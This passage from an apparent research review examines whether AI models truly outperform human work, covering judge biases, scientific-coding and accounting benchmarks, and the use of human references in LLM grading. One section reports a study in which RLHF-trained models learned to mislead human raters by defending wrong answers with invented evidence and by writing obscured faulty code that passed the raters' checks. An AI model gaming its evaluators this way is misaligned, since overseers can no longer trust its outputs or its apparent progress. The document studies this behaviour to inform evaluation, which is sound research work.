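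The error count is better evidence than any of the preferences, because a polished style can't lower it. But a claim counted as wrong only if the paper itself contained evidence against it, so the count could miss a criticism that relied on a mistaken view of the wider field. King and Worthington also didn't follow what happened to the papers, so nobody knows whether Claude's feedback would have improved them more.

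### Where human reviews came out ahead

Human reviews won in *PeerCheck* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Three experts gave scores out of ten to 160 reviews of 40 machine-learning papers, without knowing where each review came from. In a separate exercise, people with reviewing experience picked the most constructive, most specific and most faithful of the four reviews of each paper.

| Review | Average score | Most constructive | Most specific | Most faithful |
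|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 7.12 | 48% | 31% | 43% |
| Model, ordinary prompt | 5.37 | 11% | 12% | 15% |
| Model, revised prompt | 6.68 | 29% | 45% | 27% |
| Model, with retrieved human reviews as examples | 5.90 | 12% | 12% | 15% |

The models are the likelier reason this result differs from Harvard's. PeerCheck used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, which are much older than Claude Opus 4.8. Even with those models, the revised prompt, which took the model through the steps of an expert assessment, closed three quarters of the gap in average score. The quality of the human writers can't explain the difference, because the human reviews that won here were ordinary conference reviews, written without rapidPeer's pay or selection.

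The separate choices are more informative than the average. Raters most often picked the revised machine review as the most specific and the human one as the most faithful, a difference that a single overall verdict would have hidden. A review can name many sections, tables and experiments and still be wrong about them.

A more laborious method is to judge each criticism by itself. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* journals, or about nine and a half minutes on each. They marked whether the criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer gave enough evidence for it. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the top-rated human reviewer scored 48.2%. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than that human did, but their correct ones were more often important and well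 supported.

The lead disappears when whole reviews are compared. GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers, according to CMU Paper Reviewer's *Expert Annotation Study*. That is still a strong result, because each paper's top-rated reviewer is harder to match than a typical one.

The higher error rate seems to contradict the Harvard count, but the models, fields and tests differ. A scientist who knows the subject can reject a criticism that would have passed under the Harvard method because nothing in the paper contradicts it.

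Pairwise verdicts also can't measure what several reviewers contribute as a group. In the *Nature* study, two AI reviewers overlapped on 21.0% of their criticisms, and two human reviewers on only 3.1%. An editor might therefore be right to prefer each AI review to each human one and still learn more from three people than from three models.

The AAAI-26 conference added an AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers and surveyed authors, reviewers and conference officials. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the 5,834 responses favored the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey was optional and the AI reviews were labeled, so this is weaker evidence than a blind comparison. But it includes authors judging reviews of their own papers, which they know well, and the Harvard study left those readers out.

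### What people and model judges reward

If human raters were a more careful version of model judges, both would respond to the same features, and people would be less swayed by superficial ones. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, using answers to scientific questions that language models had written with citations. Researchers and PhD-level annotators, who could open the cited sources, had already chosen between pairs of answers. Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs to four model judges, which could not open the sources, and used regressions to estimate how each feature affected the choice.

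The comparisons come from two datasets, SciArena (12,249) and ResearchQA (169). The table shows how many percentage points an answer gained or lost when it had one standard deviation more of a feature than its opponent.

| Feature | SciArena: people | SciArena: model judges | ResearchQA: people | ResearchQA: model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More varied sources | +1.8 | +5.2 to +7.5 | +11.7 | +7.8 and +8.8 for two; unclear for two |
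| More citations in total | −3.5 | −12.8 for Skywork, −2.1 for Llama; unclear for two | −6.5 | No strong effect |
| Citations that don't match the reference list | Not measured | Not measured | −10.1 | No strong effect |
| Greater length | No clear effect | Strong preference from Gemma and Qwen; negligible for Skywork | +21.4 | +5.9 to +11.2 for three; none for Skywork |

Human raters penalised citations that pointed to missing references, but the model judges didn't. The penalty is sensible, since a missing reference can mean that the model that wrote the answer invented it.

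The two datasets differ on whether people or model judges favour longer answers more. In SciArena, people showed no clear preference for longer answers, while some of the model judges did. In ResearchQA, people favoured longer answers about twice as strongly as the model judge with the strongest such preference. Skywork, the only one of the four model judges trained specifically to judge, showed almost no preference for length in either dataset. Using human raters therefore doesn't guarantee that length won't influence the ratings, and a preference for length isn't inevitable in a model judge.

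The 21.4 points may overstate the effect, because all the ResearchQA pairs compare the same two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the one that wrote longer answers may also have written better ones. With only 169 comparisons, the estimate is also imprecise.

Hou and colleagues then tampered with the reference lists. Wrong years or scrambled titles made the model judges 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to prefer an answer. Swapping the web links between references, which would send a reader to the wrong papers, lowered that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points. Oddly, the judges reacted more to an incorrect past year than to a future one. The judges can evidently detect a reference that looks wrong, but this doesn't show that they check whether it supports the claim.

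The human annotators could have done that check, but they may not have. Hou and colleagues warn that even experts take shortcuts when they have no instructions on how to assess citations.

### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Human raters' weaknesses matter more when their preferences are used to train a model. A model rewarded for human approval can earn more reward by being right more often or by making errors that are harder to spot.

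Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separated the two by using tasks with known answers. They used QuALITY, which has questions about long passages, and APPS, which has programming problems. They trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback and asked people to judge whether the models' answers from before and after training were correct. The raters had 3 to 10 minutes per answer.

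After the models were trained, raters approved more of their answers, but the models were not right more often. The raters' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as correct, rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 points on the programming problems.

Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters accept 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. They approve of 65% of its answers overall. If training raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers to 64% and changes nothing else, overall approval rises to 77%. Anyone looking only at approval would conclude that the model had improved by 12 points, although it is still right only half the time.

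The researchers had not asked the model to deceive raters. On the reading task, the trained model learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. On the programming task, it wrote faulty code that was harder to read and passed the tests the raters tried. Both tactics exploit a reader who can't check everything in the time available.

The models were small by current standards and the time limits were tight, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. Raters with more time and access to the full passage would catch more errors. But most preference data comes from people who work quickly, and the answers they judge are getting longer and more technical. When such people also supply the win rates, the wins include answers with errors that training has made hard for them to notice.

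## When do independent tests confirm that the model is better?

Wen and colleagues could tell that approval had risen without correctness only because their questions had known answers. A similar check can show whether a model's win over people is real. An independent test measures the work against something other than the preferences of the judge that produced the win rate. This could be a set of hidden test cases for submitted code, a correct answer established beforehand, or a fixed professional standard for acceptable work.

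Such tests vary in how much they depend on people's preferences. When a program times code, the only preference involved is in people's choice of what to time. Checking against a known answer also involves little preference, unless someone has to assess the working. A marking scheme, such as the one on which models outscored HealthBench's physicians, reflects what the people who wrote it thought was worth a point. Acceptance by a client depends on a person's opinion of the whole piece of work. A blind comparison by experts produces another win rate, though usually with better judges.

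### Expert solutions to scientific problems

Some of the clearest wins are in scientific code. *REE* (Research Entrance Exam; Xuan, 2026) tests AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor. It has 100 open-ended problems from active research in 23 domains, and experts in the field reviewed them all. An agent starts with a working program and has up to 12 hours to improve it. The benchmark compares the result with an established expert solution to the same problem, evaluated under comparable conditions.

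Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than the expert solution on 86 of the 100 problems, GPT-6.1 Sol on 81, GLM-5.3 on 67, and Grok 4.7 on 61. The agents could test their changes on development data, but a separate set of hidden cases determined the final score, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding* (2026).

Each agent attempted each problem only once, so a second round would reverse some of these results. But EconoTimes reports that Claude beat the expert solution by more than five points on 72 problems, so it would still have won on most of the problems even if all its narrower wins were luck. Its lead over GPT-6.1 Sol is much less certain.

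REE compared the agents' programs with expert solutions, but it did not give a scientist the same starting code and 12 hours to work on it. The agents could also fit their programs to one problem and one score, while the inventor of a method usually wants it to work in many settings. Consistent with this, Xuan reports that Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol overtook the expert solutions within two hours on average, and that their best solutions mostly tailored or combined methods the field already had. That skill is valuable because much applied research consists of such work, but it is different from having better ideas than the experts.

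### Beating a paper's own code

The code that researchers published to support their own claims is harder to beat. For 47 of the 48 tasks in *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) took the code released with a computer science paper, deleted the part that was the paper's contribution, and asked agents to write something better. The agent has five hours and can submit a new version at any time to get a score on development workloads. It can't see the deleted code or the held-out workloads that decide the result, and it has no internet access, so it can't look up the original.

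To pass, the agent's final version must meet the threshold on every metric and every held-out workload. In one video-generation task, the replacement had to take at most 96% of the time the authors' code took. It also had to stay within narrow limits on three measures of picture quality, so an agent couldn't gain speed by producing worse video.

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58% of the tasks. None of the other 11 agents passed half, and there were 16 tasks that no agent passed. These results look far less impressive than REE's, but FrontierCS 2 counts successes more strictly. REE requires only a higher score on a single scale. In FrontierCS 2, most runs that beat the authors' code on the combined score still fell short on at least one metric or workload. A single overall verdict hides such shortfalls, and many wins in ordinary preference comparisons must hide them too.

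In one of the wins, the agent also contributed an idea. QuarterPIR lets someone look up a database entry without the server learning which one. In the original version, each reply carries one extra value for every group of entries. The user needs only one of these values, but asking for it alone would reveal where their previous lookup went. Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced the whole set with two checksums, using a construction that lets disk arrays rebuild two failed disks. The user already knows which two groups' values could have changed, so two checksums are enough to recover the right one. This made the replies much smaller and kept the privacy the same.

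Mang and colleagues noticed this idea only when they read the code. Most agents passed the task, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher than Muse Wonder with a far smaller saving. So the test could confirm that both programs beat the original, but readers couldn't tell a clever redesign from modest tuning by the score.

People also decide what an automatic test leaves out. Another task concerned a circuit that chooses which data packet a network switch should send next. Claude Opus 5.5 made it faster by moving every counter out of memory and into registers. Gemini 4 Argon kept the memory but changed when the circuit checks it. Both designs were faster than the authors' circuit at every size tested. According to Mang and colleagues, the designs trade off speed against size, but the pass conditions covered only correctness, throughput and delay. An engineer who needed a small circuit might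 have chosen differently.

Hidden tests also lose their value if answers leak into the material that an agent can read. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), agents improve a program over many sessions, and scripts scan the starting files for identifiers from the held-out data, names of winning methods, tuned settings and suspiciously precise numbers. The scan can't detect what a model remembers from its training data, which may include the published papers. In the video task, though, an exact copy of the authors' code would fail because it would be no faster than the original.

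### Problems with a known answer

Using unpublished problems largely avoids the worry that a model has memorized the answers. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) highlights TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics with verifiable answers. GPT-6 Astra could search the literature and write scripts, but got no hints from people. It answered 98% of the problems correctly, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem.

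The human side of this comparison is an estimate that, without AI, a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less and experts in neighbouring specialties would need considerably longer. The leading specialists would presumably also get most of the answers right, so the result is strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra is cheaper than they are, but not that it is more accurate. It also puts the model well ahead of physicists in neighbouring specialties.

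A mathematical proof is harder to grade because somebody has to read it. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, had 30 experts grade anonymous solutions to ten problems, each known to have a solution of at most 12 pages. Each AI system had 24 hours and no human help. ProofCouncil, a system built on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the problems, and GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven.

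The experts graded the writing and citations separately from the mathematics, and graded both much lower. The exposition was generally weak, and only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. The concern in the preference studies was that polished writing could hide mistakes, but here correct proofs were poorly written, so a judge who went by readability might have underrated the model.

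### Twelve accountants

In the comparisons so far, nobody did the same task as the model. Accountants did in a study by Mercor, a company that recruits experts and sells data for AI development (Barton, 2026, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*). Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants with about five and a half years' experience on average and gave them four simplified tasks from its own accounting benchmark. Each task was to close a company's books for the month by finding the right numbers in its files, doing the calculations and delivering a table of results.

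| | Accountants without AI | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About 37% on average; from 0% to about 90% | 100% on all 20 attempts |
| Time per attempt | Mostly 30 to 180 minutes | Under 10 minutes |
| Cost per grading criterion met | $10.35 | $0.21 |

Style can't explain this, since a well-presented table with the wrong figures still scores badly. But 37% can't be a fair measure of how well licensed accountants do their jobs, because if it were, very few companies would have usable accounts.

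Barton gives a convincing explanation. The tasks were originally designed to make AI models fail, so they had accumulated realistic but easy-to-miss requirements. These built on one another, and a single overlooked number could ruin the score. Someone who meets each of ten such requirements 90% of the time will meet all ten only 35% of the time. The task writers had expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%. One of them said that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results".

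The participants also had no colleagues to ask and no knowledge of the company from earlier months. Claude's 20 attempts cover only four scenarios, all of the same type. Mercor has a commercial interest in striking results about AI, although Barton says the company considered not publishing these results because people might misread them.

The study supports the claim that Claude Opus 5 is faster and more accurate than an accountant working alone without AI, but only on self-contained, clearly specified bookkeeping tasks. The lead is probably not a fluke of one model, because OpenAI's o3 had already passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and other recent models score at or near 100%. The study doesn't cover talking to clients or working out what to ask them when the files are incomplete.

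### Work that a client would accept

Much professional work has no single correct answer, but a client still has to decide whether to accept it. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that people had already completed for pay. Evaluators judge whether an agent's result is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index was introduced. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

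Anthropic's results also include Claude Opus 5.5, so it is possible to compare the same model on three tests with human work as the standard:

| Test | What counts as a success | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| REE | A higher score than an expert's program on hidden cases | 86% |
| FrontierCS 2 | Meeting every threshold set from the authors' code | 58% |
| Remote Labor Index | Work judged at least as good as a paid freelancer's | About 21% |

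Current agents are especially well suited to writing software that a program can score, because they get a score after each change and can keep working for hours until it improves. On a freelance project, an agent gets no score and has to judge for itself whether the client would be satisfied.

A second freelancer doing the same projects wouldn't match the first one every time, so the human level on this index is below 100%. Claude Fable 5.2 may therefore be closer to a typical freelancer than its score of 41.3% suggests.

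OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, leaves more room for preference. It covers documents, spreadsheets and other work products from 44 occupations. An experienced professional produces the human version, and other experts in the same occupation compare it with the model's without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at launch, equalled or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

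GDPval's percentages count a tie as a full success, while win rates usually count it as half a win. A model that wins 60 of 100 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 20 would score 80% by GDPval's method but 70% by the usual one. A GDPval score is therefore not directly comparable with a win rate over Reddit summaries.

GDPval is still much better evidence than most win rates. Its judges know the work, and its human opponents were professionals doing the kind of task they do for a living. But the judges may be impressed by formatting, as other readers are, and may miss an error in a long spreadsheet. Models can also do much worse when an organisation judges them by its own standard. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and found in November 2026 that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task.

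### Did the people have a fair chance?

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing people and models under the same conditions. This is a good way to find out who is better at a self-contained task, but it can mislead somebody who wants to know who would do a job better. An accountant does much worse without colleagues and familiarity with the company, while a model is unaffected because it had neither. For a decision about who should do the work, the right comparison is with people in their normal conditions, which may now include using AI.

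The time limit can also change the winner. In *RE-Bench* (2024), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared agents with human experts on machine-learning research tasks. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. Today's agents would do far better, but the study is still a good reason to test people at more than one time limit, because a short test favours whoever starts fastest.

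REE can't show how human experts would compare over time, because the expert solution stays the same while the agent works. Because the agent comes later, it can also draw on everything the field has published, possibly including the method it is trying to beat. A second expert could do the same, and would presumably improve on some of the established solutions if given the same starting program and 12 hours. An experiment with such experts would separate two claims that the 86% figure doesn't distinguish: that agents can improve on a field's existing programs, and that they do so better than the field's experts could.

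The latecomer's advantage applies to FrontierCS 2 as well, but an agent that beats the human code there on every measure has beaten researchers who chose the task and had strong incentives to do it well. Their reputations depended partly on how well their code performed, and the judge measured it on the workloads that their own papers reported. They probably also had far more than five hours to prepare.

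Clients were paying the freelancers in the Remote Labor Index for their work, so the freelancers had more reason to be careful than the Reddit users who wrote the reference summaries.

### What follows for summaries and chat

These tests show that some models now do some difficult tasks better than the people whose work set the standard. Biased judges and careless human work can't explain every win. A judge's preference for long or fluent answers can't make a program run faster or correct a set of accounts, and the published code in FrontierCS 2 was not careless work.

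Claude Opus 5.5's success at scientific programming is no evidence that the 91.2% win rate on Reddit summaries reflects better summaries, because that rate belongs to a small model that Ono and colleagues trained for the task. Nor is it strong evidence about Claude's performance on other kinds of work, since Claude's score drops from 86% on REE to about 21% on the Remote Labor Index.

An agent that improves a program against a sound test scores higher mainly when the program is better, whereas training on preferences also rewards whatever else the judge likes. Automatic tests have loopholes too, but held-out workloads guard against some of them. A win rate has no equivalent safeguard when the judge also supplied the training labels.

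Researchers could test summaries more independently by giving one group of readers only the poster's summary and another group only the model's, with both at the same length, and then asking factual questions about the original post. If the group that read the model's summaries answered more questions correctly, those summaries would be more informative, regardless of which ones a judge preferred. Researchers could also measure accuracy by checking each claim against the source, as King and Worthington did for peer reviews.

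Chat is harder to test this way. Some answers can be checked, such as tax advice or code. But the quality of a wedding toast or an apology depends largely on whether people like it. For such requests, the best available evidence may be the opinion of the person who asked, after they have used the answer.

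## What can human references still anchor once models exceed them?

A human answer is still useful after models beat it. Researchers can keep it as a fixed opponent, show it to the judge as a guide, use it to test whether the judge recognises good writing, or measure how far a model's style has moved from human style. Some of these uses require excellent writing, but a mediocre reference is good enough for others.

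### A fixed opponent

A stored answer stays the same, so it can be used to compare a model from 2024 with one from 2026. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of 4,258 instructions designed with this in mind. Every model's answers are compared with those of Llama 3.1 405B, and in most categories the judge is always Llama 3.1 70B. Anyone can download both models and rerun the comparison years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model that it offers only as an online service. The researchers also keep the main set of instructions private, because public test questions often end up in training data.

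HREF compares models against another model, so a fixed opponent doesn't have to be human. The advantage of a human opponent is that readers can interpret its level without knowing the benchmark. Most people have some idea of what a paid professional can do, but few know how good Llama 3.1 405B is.

The judge has to stay fixed too. The win rates over the Reddit posters can't be read as a trend, because the judges changed between studies. HREF avoids this problem, but its main judge, Llama 3.1 70B, also had the highest score of the 37 models in its first results.

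That top score was 49.8%, which left plenty of room for better models. As scores approach the ceiling, the differences between strong models shrink, and Lyu and colleagues expect researchers to need more prompts to tell them apart. Commissioning better references would make room for improvement again, but the new scores would not be comparable with earlier ones unless researchers used both sets of references for a while to see how the scores correspond.

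### Showing the reference to the judge

In reference-guided grading, the judge uses a reference answer to help it grade a model's answer or choose between two. The reference is useful even if it's no better than the model's answer, as long as it contains something the judge doesn't know.

This is easiest to see with questions that have a right answer. For *No Free Labels* (2025), financial professionals wrote 160 difficult questions with answers, and graded 1,200 responses from language models to these and other questions. Without a correct reference, model judges agreed closely with the professionals only on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves. Giving the judges answers written by experts largely solved the problem.

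*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) used two Qwen models to grade 4,530 answers about a type of solar cell. Without the answer key, neither could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. With it, the 14-billion-parameter judge was correct 88% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter judge 85%. The smaller judge still accepted 17% of the wrong answers. It accepted 32.5% of all answers, although the judges' error rates imply that only about 20% were right.

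LLM judges often score answers too generously when they have no reference. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges' knowledge of the task they were grading, and how their performance changed with the presence and position of a reference in the prompt, in three languages. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) also found, with 12 judges, that scores cluster near the top of the scale without a reference, because most answers look good in isolation.

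A reference can matter even more for writing, where there is no single right answer. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAVEL*, built 1,258 writing tasks from professional fiction, essays, reports and contracts in Chinese and English. They worked backwards, starting from a finished text and producing an instruction that could have led to it. For 200 of the tasks, 36 people with a background in writing rated texts by nine models. The researchers then checked how often the judge, GPT-5.2, ranked two texts in the same order as these experts:

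| What the judge's prompt contained | Filling a gap | Expanding an outline | Revising a draft | Writing a whole piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric, traits to look for and reference | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| No rubric | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| No traits | 78% | 82% | 78% | 76% |
| No reference | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

Removing the reference hurt the judge's performance the most in all four tasks. For whole pieces, the judge did little better than chance without it. The instructions for whole pieces are short and come with no outline or surrounding text, so the reference is the judge's main guide to what the piece should be like. The effect may be smaller in other evaluations, because the researchers derived these instructions from the references, which may contain details of the assignment that the instructions leave out.

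Models wrote 10.5% of these references. The researchers had three models, including GPT-4o, attempt each task, and replaced the professional's text when a model's version won a blind comparison. It would be wrong to call the replacements human references, but using them to guide a judge makes sense because the quality of the guide matters more than who wrote it. The low replacement rate also suggests that these professionals were much harder to beat than Reddit posters, although they had an advantage because the instructions were based on their own texts.

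HREF includes a more direct test of human references. Lyu and colleagues collected 438 instructions with human answers and formed 1,752 pairs of model answers. Four people judged each pair without seeing the human answer. Including that answer in the judge's prompt had a small effect on how often the judge agreed with people:

| Judge | Without the human answer | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.4% | 62.6% |
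| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.8% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.2% | 67.9% |
| The smallest Llama 3.1 | 58.7% | 56.8% |

There was little room for improvement, because by the same measure people agreed with one another only 67.0% of the time. The benefit was larger on tasks with checkable answers. Llama 3.1 70B's agreement rose from 64.8% to 73.0% for questions about a supplied text, but fell from 65.3% to 62.5% for brainstorming. Human answers also helped every judge more than GPT-4 Turbo's did.

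Lyu and colleagues then had the same judges compare the human answers directly with the models' answers, and all the judges strongly preferred the models'. The researchers suspect that the judges were responding to style, but no people made the comparison, so the models' answers may simply have been better. Either way, the human answers were useful as references even though they lost the direct comparison. A dull answer can still contain the correct figure, which a judge needs to choose between two polished answers that disagree.

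### When the reference misleads

A good answer can differ from the reference, and a judge may count the differences as faults. For the post about the beach date, the poster's own summary says he is "terrified" and mentions a three-year relationship. The feedback model's summary says he is a bit nervous, mentions cycling and leaves out the relationship. A judge with only the poster's summary to guide it could mark the model's summary down for getting the mood wrong, inventing the cycling and omitting the relationship. If the judge also had the post, it could see that the cycling is real and that the poster is only "a bit scared", so only the criticism about the relationship would remain.

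*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured this effect on news summaries. Judges looked for errors, and the study tracked their precision, the share of reported errors that were real. Showing the judge the article improved precision, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of the improvement. The reference didn't help without the article either. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.552 with only the reference and 0.565 with neither (chance is 0.5). However, a reference did help on questions with a single right answer.

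These results don't necessarily conflict with RAVEL's. A news summary has a source, so a judge that has read the article gains little from seeing someone else's selection of facts. An original essay has no source to check it against, so a good essay on the same subject at least gives the judge a standard. The difference in the judges' tasks may also matter, since RAVEL's judge compared the quality of two texts and didn't have to list their errors.

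References can make a judge too strict on factual questions as well. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions against official answers. It rejected 10.8% of all the answers even though people considered them correct, and accepted only 0.9% that people considered wrong. It therefore rejected about 15% of the answers people considered correct, some of them because they gave less detail than the official answer, even though they agreed with it.

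The problem is worse when a program only measures how similar an answer is to the reference. HREF does this for open questions, where similarity to the human answer matched people's choices slightly better than the model judges did. GPT4All 13B Snoozy, an old and weak model, wins 90.2% of comparisons on open questions but only 9.9% overall, while Mistral Large wins 58.8% on open questions and 47.6% overall. The human answers to open questions may be short, which would make them more similar to the answers of a model that writes little. Human raters preferred the shorter answer to an open question 61.6% of the time, so always picking the shorter one would have matched their choices better than measuring similarity did.

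Similarity scores also depend on which person wrote the reference. *References Matter* (2025) used three datasets with several human summaries per document, and scored each human summary by its overlap with the others. On one dataset of news articles, different people's summaries of the same article scored about 35 points apart on average, on a scale of 100, while the scores of all the models' summaries covered less than 20 points. A good summary can therefore get a low score because another person chose different facts or words.

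When each document had one randomly chosen reference, ROUGE and BLEU, the two most common measures of word overlap, often ranked models differently depending on which references were chosen. One version of ROUGE needed five to ten references to rank models as consistently as a meaning-based measure did with one. For models from 2017 to 2019, using more references also brought the scores closer to human ratings. For more recent language models, the scores had little or no correlation with human ratings, regardless of the number of references.

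Collecting several references also lets a researcher keep the best one. In the same study, four language models and five people summarized 48 documents, and three students rated the summaries. The models' average ratings were mostly a little higher than the humans'. But when the students picked the best of the nine summaries, they chose a human one about 45% of the time, not far below the 56% expected if all nine were equally good. The best of five human summaries is therefore a much stronger reference than the average one.

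### Testing the judge with expert writing

Researchers can also test a judge by having it grade answers whose quality they already know. For every case in *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, the judges grade the models' essays alongside three controls: the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and a text that only repeats the facts. A sound judge should give the reference solution a high score and the other two controls low ones. This check on the grading scale is useful but fairly easy to pass, because the judge has the reference solution in its prompt. It could recognise a copy of that solution and still fail to recognise a good one that takes a different approach.

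In a harder test, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026, *Aligning Autoresearch*) removed one section, such as the abstract or the conclusion, from well-regarded computer science papers. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each wrote a replacement of about the same length, and both models also judged the results. They preferred the models' sections to the experts' in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge. The researchers then had GPT-5.6 devise a way to generate a rubric for each section. With those rubrics, the models' sections scored higher every time.

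Li and colleagues concluded that the judges were wrong and looked for criteria that would favour the experts. They started with a prompt that generates rubrics and tested it on 52 sections from 13 papers, holding out five of the papers for checking. In each round, another model was given the score gap between the human and machine-written sections, along with the worst failures, and rewrote the prompt to shift the gap in the humans' favour. On the held-out papers, changing only the criteria raised the experts' average score from 3.4 to 5.0 and lowered the score of Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, from 7.6 to 2.7.

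The new criteria are reasonable. The early rubrics listed the claims and results that a section should convey, so they rewarded what the researchers call a "mini-paper", a section that restates the whole paper. Experts leave out most of that material on purpose. The new rubrics gave more credit for choosing the right details, being concise and keeping to the section's purpose.

But the argument is circular. The researchers decided in advance that the experts wrote better, then searched for criteria under which the experts won. That search could succeed even if the models wrote better. If experts used more semicolons than models, for example, a rubric that rewarded semicolons would reverse the verdict without measuring quality. The instructions required criteria based on "genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells", but a language model decided which criteria met that requirement.

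The rubrics worked on papers that played no part in the search, and they also worked with GPT-5.6 as the judge. This shows that they capture a consistent difference between human and machine sections, but a detector of AI text would pass the same checks. More persuasively, the human lead over GPT-5.6 was larger when the human had written better, at 1.39 points for well-written papers, 0.95 for average ones and 0.37 for poorly written ones. A rubric that only recognised human authorship should give all three groups about the same lead. However, this check depends on the papers having been sorted accurately, and it would mean little if the sorting and the rubrics reflected the same taste.

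Li and colleagues also used the rubrics to train Qwen3.5 27B, then compared its writing blind with that of the untrained version. They preferred the trained model 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and 19 to 1 on stories. So training on the rubrics improved the writing in ways these readers valued, which training on a trivial feature such as semicolon use probably would not have done. But both texts in these comparisons came from models. No one compared the experts' sections with the models' sections blind, so the study doesn't show whether the judges were wrong to prefer the models.

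The missing experiment would only require other experts to choose between the two versions. In LitReview Arena, experts did this for literature reviews and preferred the human drafts. That makes the assumption plausible for other academic writing, but the result could differ for abstracts or newer models.

The scoring system could also hide when a model overtakes the experts. Li and colleagues set the expert's score at 10 and graded each model with three sets of rubrics, counting only the lowest result. The trained Qwen scored 11.3, 10.4 and 9.6, so its overall score was 9.6. The researchers had good reason to discount the first two scores, because they had trained the model on those rubrics. GPT-5.6 wasn't trained on them and still scored 11.5 on the second set, although that set targeted Qwen's weaknesses. If researchers treat every score above 10 as a reason to look for stricter criteria,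 a model that writes better than the experts will look like one that has exploited the rubric.

### What win rates miss about style and variety

A win rate is based on comparing one answer with another, so it doesn't show whether a model's answers are all alike. Suppose a thousand people ask a model for a wedding toast, and each gets a toast built around the same joke. Each toast might be better than what the person would have written alone, and the model would have a very high win rate. Only someone who read many of the toasts would notice the lack of variety.

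Collections of human answers provide a standard for how varied models' answers should be. *References Matter* found that summaries of the same document were more alike when written by different language models than when written by different people.

Human text can also show which stage of training changes a model's style. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with post-trained versions, which have also learned to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Both continued the same human-written openings of news articles, stories, essays, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. The researchers kept only continuations within 20% of the human original's length.

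They then measured how much each text overlapped with a large collection of public writing from before 2023. For each word, they found the longest phrase starting there that also appears somewhere in the collection, and averaged the lengths:

$$\rho(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of words in text $t$, and $\ell_i$ is the length of the longest matching phrase that starts at word $i$. If a five-word text has matches of 3, 2, 1, 2 and 1 words, its score is $9/5$, or 1.8. In all five kinds of writing, the human text scored highest, the base models came next and the post-trained models scored lowest.

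The difference was even larger with AI detectors. Pangram, the most accurate detector in the study, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts as AI-written but only 9.2% of the base models'. The recognisable AI style therefore comes mostly from post-training and isn't inevitable in machine-written text. The comparison treats post-training as a single step, so it doesn't separate the effect of preference training from that of instruction tuning. Less overlap with older writing also isn't a fault in itself, since clichés overlap with it a great deal.

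Human text can reveal changes that a judge overlooks. Li and colleagues counted features of style in story continuations by human authors and by Qwen3.5 27B. In one version of the training, they added a reward for matching the human counts:

| | Human authors | Qwen before training | Trained on rubrics | Trained on rubrics and human counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence length (words) | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
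| Standard deviation of sentence length | 12.6 | 6.4 | 14.8 | 12.2 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Question and exclamation marks per 100 words | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

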